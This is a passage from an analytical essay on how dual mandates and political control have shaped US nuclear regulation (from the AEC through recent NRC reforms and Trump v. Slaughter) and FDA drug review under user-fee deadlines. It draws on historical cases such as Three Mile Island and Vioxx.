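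Palfrey eventually gave way. On 18 June, after showing Holifield a draft, Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that a major accident was now even less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had estimated. Ramey persuaded a trade journal not to mention the new study. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a proposed reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In an October article in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study.

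That spring the AEC had also reached an unwritten understanding with the coal industry that the AEC would not attack coal for polluting the air and the industry would not attack nuclear power over safety. The AEC could make this trade only because it promoted nuclear power as well as regulating its safety.

Walker thinks that Seaborg's letter summarised the findings accurately, if delicately, and that engineers lost no vital insight, since it was obvious that a larger reactor could do more damage. Even so, Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulation. The industry saw drafts that the public did not. The separation of 1961 did nothing to prevent this, because the regulators no longer reported to the general manager but still reported to the commissioners. Beck evidently shared the commissioners' worries about the industry, and he proposed the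 vaguer version three months before they heard about the problem.

### Calvert Cliffs

Outsiders had more success in court. From January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act required every federal agency to consider how its activities affected the environment. The AEC interpreted the law narrowly. It would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, have its licensing boards consider the environment only if someone raised the subject, and wait until March 1971 to begin.

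Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, which a utility was building on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act".

The AEC's dual mandate was probably only part of the reason it was reluctant to do environmental reviews. Its regulatory staff were already swamped with applications, and a regulator with only a safety mission might have been just as reluctant. Lee attributes similar selective attention to agencies that stick to a core mission. The influence of the dual mandate is clearer in the dispute over waste heat. Power plants of all kinds warm the rivers and lakes that cool them, nuclear plants more than most. The AEC argued, and the courts agreed, that it had no legal power to regulate this. But when members of Congress offered to give it the power, it objected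 unless the same rules covered coal plants, because it did not want nuclear power to be at a disadvantage.

At Calvert Cliffs, judges, who held none of the five controls, overruled the AEC when the people who did hold them had not. They could do so because Congress had put into law a duty that citizens could enforce. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Evidently a new chairman could do a good deal to rebalance the agency without Congress changing its promotion mission, but the next chairman could have reversed the change.

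### The emergency cooling hearings

Schlesinger also inherited the problem of emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho let the water escape through a break in an electrically heated model of a reactor core, then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the coolant from reaching the core, and it ran out through the same break. The model was only nine inches long, against 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a real reactor in other ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real systems would behave.

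The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee. Walker and Wellock explain that the timing was bad because utilities were pressing for faster licensing and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder reactor. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC published interim criteria that in effect limited reactors' operating temperatures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an activist group, called the criteria vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. To avoid repeating the same argument for every reactor, the AEC decided to hold one public hearing for all of them.

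The hearing began in January 1972 and took 135 days, spread over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who were on the critics' side, report that a board of AEC employees took evidence from the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups.

The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts about the interim criteria. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their colleagues in 1971 that the calculations were too uncertain to justify licensing. The advisory committee of outside experts did not take part in the hearing. Its chairman, Siess, told Schlesinger in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the committee would give advice only in written reports that reflected a consensus. This protected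 its members from hostile questions but kept any disagreements among them private.

By April 1973 the regulatory staff was proposing its own changes, set out in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The final rule made some small but important revisions to the interim criteria.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), complainants argued that the AEC had based its interim criteria on presumptions and beliefs, revealing its zeal for nuclear energy. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or cut their power because of the criteria's alleged weakness (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975). The final rule stayed fairly close to the interim one, so the staff may well have been roughly right about the engineering. If so, the AEC's secrecy did more harm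 than its rule, because once people knew that the AEC had hidden the tests, they had little reason to believe it had written the rule to protect them.

### What Congress did in 1974

By the early 1970s, critics of nuclear power were attacking the agency's dual mandate, and one compared it to letting a fox guard a henhouse. But people who wanted more reactors also supported the split. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably license them faster. Congress gave "more efficient management" as the aim in the official title of the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*.

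President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and it took effect the following January. Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work as follows:

- The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme, the laboratories, the plants that enriched uranium and the development of new reactors. Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy in 1977.
- The NRC, an independent commission with five members, took over licensing, inspection and the writing of safety rules.

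Congress also gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Without it, the NRC would have had to get its safety data from the agency developing the reactors, much as the AEC's regulators had. Under 42 USC 5845, the NRC's commissioners appoint and can remove the office's director, and other federal agencies must provide the NRC with information and research services in return for payment. The NRC could therefore choose its own research questions and pay for experiments, including at laboratories that now belonged to the agency developing the reactors. It did not have to build a second set of laboratories, but it still depended on that agency's equipment and expertise.

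The split changed some of the five controls more than others. The commissioners could still overrule their staff, but they no longer had to find customers for reactors. The president still chose the commissioners, and Congress approved the budget. The Joint Committee survived the split, but Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. The safety staff did much the same work as before.

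The NRC was more open than the AEC about accident estimates. In 1965 the AEC had withheld estimates that looked bad for the industry. In 1972 it commissioned a new study of the chances of a severe accident, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published the final version in October 1975, with a summary that described the risk as very small compared with fires, dam failures and air crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC complained that the data did not support the summary. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of it, even though it favored the industry.

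### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments did not clearly show the leak, and the operators reduced the flow from the emergency cooling system, which had started as designed. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

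President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) delivered its report on 30 October. The report noted that one purpose of the 1974 Act had been to separate the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power, but it quoted a serving NRC commissioner who still thought the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

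The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. For example, NRC staff would label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then finish licensing any one of them without solving it. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind it for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its approach to licensing and design.

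One commissioner's remark is weak evidence of an agency-wide attitude, but the preoccupation with licensing is easier to believe. That preoccupation may not have come from the AEC's mission of promotion, because Nixon had wanted the new agency partly to speed up licensing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would also predict it in any agency that earns credit for licences, even one with no duty to promote.

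The regulators had also wrongly assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe, and they had paid little attention to small failures like the stuck valve. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. A regulator with no sympathy for the industry could have made the same technical mistake.

Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, rather than making the agency more independent of the president. The NRC kept its commissioners, but it set up an office to study reports from operating plants and decided to station at least two inspectors at every site. It also stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. When critics called for a halt to licensing over emergency cooling in 1971, the AEC arranged a public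 hearing instead. This comparison slightly favours the NRC, which was responding to an accident in which a core had melted.

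## Pressure on a regulator after the split: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Kemeny's commission worried that the NRC was too close to the industry. Supporters of nuclear power later made the opposite complaint, arguing that an agency held responsible only for accidents has no reason to consider the harm of leaving plants unbuilt. For almost thirty years from the end of the 1970s, no company applied to build a new nuclear plant in the United States.

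### The case for the old arrangement

Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped found the reactor company ThorCon, thinks the dual mandate was right. He says the plants that the AEC licensed in the late 1960s made some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. France built most of its reactors while its nominal safety regulator was part of the Ministry of Industry and the state utility in effect set its own standards. Japan built some 60 reactors, in under four years each on average, with a regulator inside the ministry responsible for energy supply. The United States, France and Japan all later created regulators with only a safety mission, and Devanney says stagnation followed.

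A regulator responsible only for safety faces no penalty for refusing a reactor, and it is not responsible for pollution from the coal plant that runs instead. When Devanney asked Indonesian regulators to balance the hazards of coal and nuclear power, one replied, "My job is to make nuclear power as safe as possible." Devanney objects that such a regulator treats the forgone benefit of a reactor as zero, although that benefit includes the lives that cleaner power would have saved. Devanney would prefer a market with a well-defined compensation scheme or, failing that, a single agency that both provides the power and decides how safe is safe enough.

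Japan is an awkward example because its regulator was still inside the energy ministry when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did, and within fourteen months Japan had shut down every reactor it had. Devanney accepts that a country that neglects safety may end up rejecting the technology, which is roughly what happened in Japan. The American example is also weaker than it looks, because manufacturers sold several early plants at fixed prices to win customers and lost heavily on them, so their shareholders paid for some of that cheap electricity.

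### Slow votes

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, makes a more cautious version of the argument in *The NRC’s Problem Isn’t Caution. It’s Architecture*. It attributes the problem to how the commissioners decide. Since about 2016 they have taken much longer to vote, and they now meet their own timeliness goals in only a small minority of cases. Some commissioners weigh factors that others think the law forbids them to consider, and a commissioner who disagrees can decline to vote, with little consequence and no dissent on the record.

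The NRC has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. When two seats are empty, all three remaining commissioners must take part, so any one of them can block a decision indefinitely by withholding a vote.

The institute gives no average voting times, so it is hard to say how much the delays matter. The safety mission the institute points to can't explain the delays alone, because the NRC had that mission for four decades before the votes slowed down. Vacancies and partisanship, which the institute also mentions, seem more likely causes.

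### Cost, demand and interest rates

Nuclear power had several other problems at about the time Congress split the AEC. Before 1973, American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double it every decade. Growth then fell to less than half that rate, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

Long-term interest rates more than doubled between the early 1970s and 1981. Suppose a utility spends $100 million at the end of each year for ten years to build a plant. At 7% interest it owes about $1.38 billion when the plant opens, and at 14% it owes about $1.93 billion. If it spends the same $1 billion over five years, it owes about $1.15 billion at 7% and $1.32 billion at 14%. High interest rates therefore hurt slow projects most, and delays caused by a regulator do more damage when rates are high. This makes it hard to divide the blame between the NRC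 and the economy.

The NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, so the lack of a licence was evidently not what stopped most of them from being built. Companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others never started construction, largely because natural gas had become cheap.

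Regulation can still make a plant too expensive even if the NRC never refuses a licence. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval. The NRC approved the design, but NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of the power had risen and too few utilities had signed up. Excessive caution probably made nuclear power more expensive, but it is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

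American nuclear power has a good safety record, and no core has melted at a power plant since Three Mile Island. But the NRC has not been as single-minded about safety as its critics suggest. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, then let it run for several more weeks. When workers did inspect it, they found that the plant had come close to a serious accident. Acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency, whose only mission was safety, had delayed the inspection largely to spare the owner money.

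### Telling the regulator to count benefits

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the NRC's own lawyers argued that the agency still had no authority to weigh those benefits in its decisions, and the commissioners had to settle the matter by a vote. Since January 2025 the NRC's mission has been to protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

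The word "enabling" does not give the NRC a duty to promote reactors, but it moves the agency partway back towards a dual mandate. The Breakthrough Institute calls the change the most important reform available but admits that it has not yet made licensing faster. The institute wants commissioners to treat safety, security and legal compliance as requirements that every project must meet, and to compare benefits only among the options that meet them.

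This would prevent a promoter from getting a known danger accepted by promising cheap power. But it doesn't settle how high the safety threshold should be, which is what most disputes at the NRC are about. People who think the threshold is too high usually argue from the benefits it blocks.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, which aimed to speed up licensing and set 18-month deadlines for decisions on new reactors. According to the NRC, it also called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and guidance. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the most consequential in a generation. In September, gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, described a proposal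 that covered plants already running as well as new ones.

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. The NRC limits the dose from a plant to 100 millirem a year for a member of the public and 5,000 for a worker. Plants must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits, a principle known as ALARA. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. By a commonly used estimate, a year at the public limit adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and a year at the workers' limit about 1 in 400. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that below a few hundred millirem, it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

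The NRC wants to keep its radiation dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC also expects industry practice to keep doses low. The change was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

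Nieh has a point about ambiguity, since a plant can rarely be sure that it has done everything "reasonable". But ALARA is also the part of the radiation rules that explicitly weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit. The dose limits work like the Breakthrough Institute's gates, and ALARA applies once a plant meets them. Dropping it would reduce the balancing that the NRC's critics have asked for. Workers have more reason to worry about this than neighbours, because their dose limit is fifty times higher.

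Two other changes affect the people who can question a licence. According to Newsroom America's summary, the NRC finalised a rule on 30 October that is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. In November it narrowed the work of its advisory committee of outside experts, whose warning about the reactor near Detroit the AEC had tried to keep private. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reprinted NRC release, says the committee will concentrate on novel designs and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supported the change. Experts may well waste time reviewing a tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but the committee's role now depends heavily on who decides which designs are familiar.

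### Reactors that the Energy Department approves

The Department of Energy can authorise test reactors under its own programmes without an NRC licence, and in 2025 it chose ten companies for a fast-track scheme. The War Department, as the government now calls the Defense Department, can authorise reactors too. A company that wants to sell power commercially still needs the NRC, but the order calls for a quicker route for designs either department has tested. It directs the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the departments have already addressed.

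The rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 is milder. An applicant can cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that the reactor's safety features work, but must show how it meets the NRC's requirements and account for any change in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), another reprinted release, describes the NRC as still "independently evaluating" each commercial project.

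Reusing good test data makes sense, but the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and Congress gave the NRC a research office in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on evidence from the reactors' developer. McDermott reports that the department has already stopped using ALARA. If NRC reviewers keep asking their own questions about each design, the route saves time and does little harm. If they come to treat the department's approval as settled, an agency that promotes nuclear power will have made part of the safety decision.

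### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

In mid-June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose second term was due to run until 2029 (Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025)). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before (the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The dismissal email gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman later told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

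The law gave NRC commissioners the same removal protection as members of the Federal Trade Commission. Hanson said that his dismissal was without cause and contrary to law. The Union of Concerned Scientists condemned it in *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025). The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents nuclear professionals, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors.

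### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves standing

A year later the Supreme Court struck down that protection at the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority treated writing binding rules and enforcing them against companies as executive power. The NRC does both and also grants licences, so the same reasoning very likely applies to its commissioners. The dissent named the NRC among the agencies that would probably lose their independence.

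Lawyers differ slightly on how much the Court has settled. In *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond says that no legal doctrine now stops a president from firing an energy commissioner over a disagreement. Ari Peskoe of Harvard points out that the ruling does not explicitly end protection from dismissal at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, so a dismissed commissioner could still sue. The same is true of the NRC, though such a suit would be unlikely to succeed.

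The majority argued that voters can punish bad decisions only if they know whom to blame. It added that agencies shielded from the president tend to become more subservient to Congress, and the AEC's dealings with the Joint Committee support this. But shielding regulators sometimes changed the outcome. Jody Freeman, who co-wrote the study of dam licences, told Clark and colleagues that energy commissioners had resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but doubted that they would do so again.

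Anyone designing an independent commission that issues binding orders, on AI or anything else, can no longer count on removal protection for its members. Congress can still require several members, staggered terms, Senate approval and a limit on how many belong to one party, but these requirements are weaker without removal protection. As the dissent pointed out, a president can get around a party limit by firing every member from the other party, and could in principle leave only the chair.

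The NRC's quorum requirement gives a president some reason not to fire commissioners. A president can fire one by email, but a replacement needs the Senate's consent. If a president fires too many, the commission loses its quorum and the commissioners cannot approve the reactors the president wants. This protects the public only when the president wants reactors approved. A president who wanted no new reactors could prevent them by leaving the seats empty.

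Congress has two other ways to protect a reviewer's judgement. It can set up a body that only investigates and reports, since the majority said that Congress may have independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Such a body could publish a warning but could not block anything. Even its protection is uncertain, because the dissent thought the ruling also threatened the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents. Congress can also protect lower-level officials, because a precedent from 1886 still allows job protection for those appointed by a department head. For now, the engineer who estimates a risk has more legal protection than the commissioner who acts on the estimate, although the dissent feared that the majority's logic would eventually apply to lower-level officials too.

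### Who holds the controls now

The NRC has kept most of its formal powers since 2024, but the president has gained a good deal of influence over how it uses them.

| Control | Before 2025 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say no? | The commissioners and their staff | The same for commercial plants; the Energy or War Department for reactors it authorises itself |
| Who can overrule that no? | Courts, or Congress by passing a law | Also the president in practice, by replacing commissioners |
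| Who appoints and removes? | The president appoints with the Senate's consent and removes only for cause | The president appoints with the Senate's consent and can probably remove at will |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress, which has the NRC recover most of it through fees on the industry | The same |
| Who may publish? | The NRC | The NRC, though the White House reviews significant rules first |

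A separate order of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review before issuing them. An official who wants a rule changed can now ask for the change during that review, without a public vote by the commissioners and without firing anyone.

### Electricity for AI

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity drives much of this pressure. They cite a forecast that generative AI will raise data centres' power demand by 160% by 2030, and say that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Since nobody can build that many reactors in time, they argue, the companies' urgency puts pressure on whatever seems to cause delay, including ALARA,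 the linear no-threshold model and the NRC's independence.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object that if a reactor serves only a company's data centres, the people living near it take on a risk without getting the electricity. They think safety culture could suffer because AI companies have been investing in the reactor developers they hope to buy from.

The administration connects nuclear power to AI. McDermott ties Trump's goal of quadrupling nuclear output to surging demand from data centres and AI. *White House fires NRC commissioner* (Behr, 2025) reported that Hanson's dismissal fuelled speculation about a stronger White House role in regulating the reactors that Trump calls key to powering AI. But the campaign to loosen regulation began before the AI boom. Devanney's argument is about climate and cheap power, and the ADVANCE Act drew votes from both parties before Trump returned to office.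 AI has probably made the campaign more urgent and given it richer backers.

Supporters of the changes mainly reply that safety is not suffering. Nieh insists that the NRC is not lowering its standards and that the dose limits are not changing, and the Breakthrough Institute argues that delay means losing clean energy. Neither point fully answers Guerra and Khlaaf, who object partly to who gets to decide. A regulator could be right to drop ALARA and still have dropped it because the president wanted reactors quickly. When commissioners know they can be dismissed, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that was the reason.

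## Deadlines, fees and office rank: drug regulation

In 1940, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left a parent department that had a promotional role, more than thirty years before Congress split the AEC. The FDA has no duty to sell medicines, but it has come under pressure to approve them quickly. For decades, the officials who had approved a drug also decided what to do if it proved harmful.

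### Out of the Agriculture Department

The FDA grew out of a laboratory that a chemist set up in the new Department of Agriculture in 1862, according to Janssen (1981), an FDA historian. In 1906 Congress banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade and told the department's chemists to enforce the ban. But the department existed mainly to help farmers, and its secretary could overrule the chemists. When the chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, tried to keep certain preservatives out of food, the secretary appointed a board of outside scientists, who disagreed with him about the best known preservative. Wiley resigned in 1912.

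According to the FDA's own history, the department moved its non-regulatory research elsewhere in 1927 and left behind an agency that only regulated. The agency's budget still came through the department. Apple growers at the time sprayed their trees with lead arsenate, and the agency limited how much could stay on the fruit. The historian James Whorton describes in *Before Silent Spring* (1974) how Clarence Cannon, a Missouri congressman with apple growers in his district, got Congress in 1937 to forbid the agency to spend money studying whether the residues harmed people.

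In June 1940 President Roosevelt moved the FDA to the new Federal Security Agency, which handled health, education and social insurance. He told Congress that the FDA's work had little to do with the Agriculture Department's basic functions, and consumer groups had long complained that the department sided with growers. That summer the Federal Security Agency loosened the limit on lead residues, relying on a study by government doctors, so the move didn't make regulation stricter across the board.

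The FDA is now part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary can still overrule it. In the best-known case, the secretary was too cautious. The FDA was ready in 2011 to let girls of any age buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but Secretary Kathleen Sebelius refused. A federal judge overturned her refusal in 2013.

### The drug lag

In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 that they were effective. In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months (Harvard Gazette, 2008), but reviews slowed as the agency added steps after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

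By the 1970s some doctors were complaining of a "drug lag". William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that among drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. He also estimated that one British drug, the beta blocker practolol, could prevent about 10,000 American deaths a year among heart attack survivors. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from long-term use in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers turned out to protect survivors without that damage, and Americans waited for those too.

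In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each month of delay means more than 800 preventable deaths. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, says companies also develop fewer drugs when approval is slow and expensive, a loss that review times do not capture. AIDS patients had the most urgent complaint, since many expected to die before the FDA finished its reviews, and in 1988 activists besieged its headquarters.

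### Decision dates in exchange for fees

Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to decide by a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes these deadlines. The FDA has six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease that has no satisfactory remedy. For other drugs it originally had twelve months, and since 1997 it has had ten. It promises to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and if it fails, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff.

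Congress must renew the law every five years, and the FDA first negotiates its new goals with the industry. By 2008 fees were paying for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. So the industry has some influence over the budget, the fourth of the five controls, although Congress makes the final decision.

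Speed thus became the measured task, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But the FDA promises only to decide by the deadline, which it can meet by refusing a drug as well as by approving it.

The fee law also affected work that had no deadlines. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market. To collect the fees, it had to spend a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on reviews, so when money was short it cut spending elsewhere.

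The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. The best estimate of the benefit comes from the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who calculated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost no more than about 56,000 years. By these figures, the law did more good than harm even at the low end of the range. But they counted only the harm from withdrawn drugs, not from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market with a stronger warning.

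The critics' most visible evidence was the withdrawal of approved drugs. Lurie and Wolfe, two doctors at the consumer group Public Citizen, counted a record three withdrawals within a year in the late 1990s. Over a longer period, the increase looks small. GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it.

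### Approvals just before the deadline

An unchanged average could still hide a problem with the drugs that the FDA hurried. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, tested this in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among new drugs approved under the fee law, they compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. The deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the strongest that a drug's label can carry.

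The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug center, as saying that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's team put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group. The two sides were evidently counting different things, perhaps because the FDA sets a new deadline whenever a company resubmits an application.

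In July Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that many were missing from the FDA's own records too. In the corrected data, 15% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn or given a boxed warning, compared with 5% of the others, up from 14% and 3%. The correction lowers the odds ratio from roughly 5 to a little over 3. The result rests on about 13 deadline drugs and 11 others with these problems, so a few disputed warnings could change it a good deal.

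In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950. They found very strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one still under review in its fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992. For ordinary drugs, they bunched in the twelfth month at first, then in the tenth after the deadline moved there.

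Their evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for deadline approvals, and the odds of a withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. But withdrawals are rare, so the second figure could plausibly range from about 1.5 to 32. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then reanalysed the study with what they called a clean data set and extra control variables, and the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken positions in the dispute.

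In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (*JAMA*, 2017), a separate group, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety alert. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to the deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that haste alone does not make drugs dangerous.

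A likelier explanation is that the FDA approves easy drugs early and takes until the deadline to decide on doubtful ones. It can either approve a doubtful drug on time or refuse it and ask for more data, so some of the comparison drugs had probably been through an extra round of review. On this view, the deadline matters because it ends debate over the hardest cases. In a 2003 survey by the HHS Inspector General, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of reviews and having too little time with outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go to an advisory committee.

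Officials can behave this way without a statute or industry fees. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea fell in December, more than twice what an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at month ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more adverse effects, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to regulators trying to finish pending work.

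More staff might have sped up reviews as much as deadlines did, with less risk. Carpenter and his 2008 co-authors argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient. This is plausible, but Congress has no easy way to ensure that an agency uses new staff to go faster. The industry agreed to pay fees because it got deadlines in return.

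### An office that could only advise

After approval, the weaker party was usually the FDA's own safety staff. The FDA's drug center contained an Office of New Drugs, which decided whether to approve a drug, and a much smaller Office of Drug Safety, which studied reports of harm from drugs on the market. If the safety office thought a drug needed a warning or should come off the market, it sent a recommendation to the Office of New Drugs, which could ignore it. The reviewers in the larger office knew each drug well and had to weigh its benefits. Acting on a recommendation could also mean admitting that they had made a mistake.

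Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, made this arrangement notorious. The FDA approved it in 1999. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order label changes, so it negotiated with Merck for more than a year, and the label did not include the heart data until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial showed that it doubled the risk of heart problems.

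Merck still argued in court that the danger began only after 18 months of taking Vioxx. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) explains that this defence relied on a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the journal had to correct because of a statistical error by Merck. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

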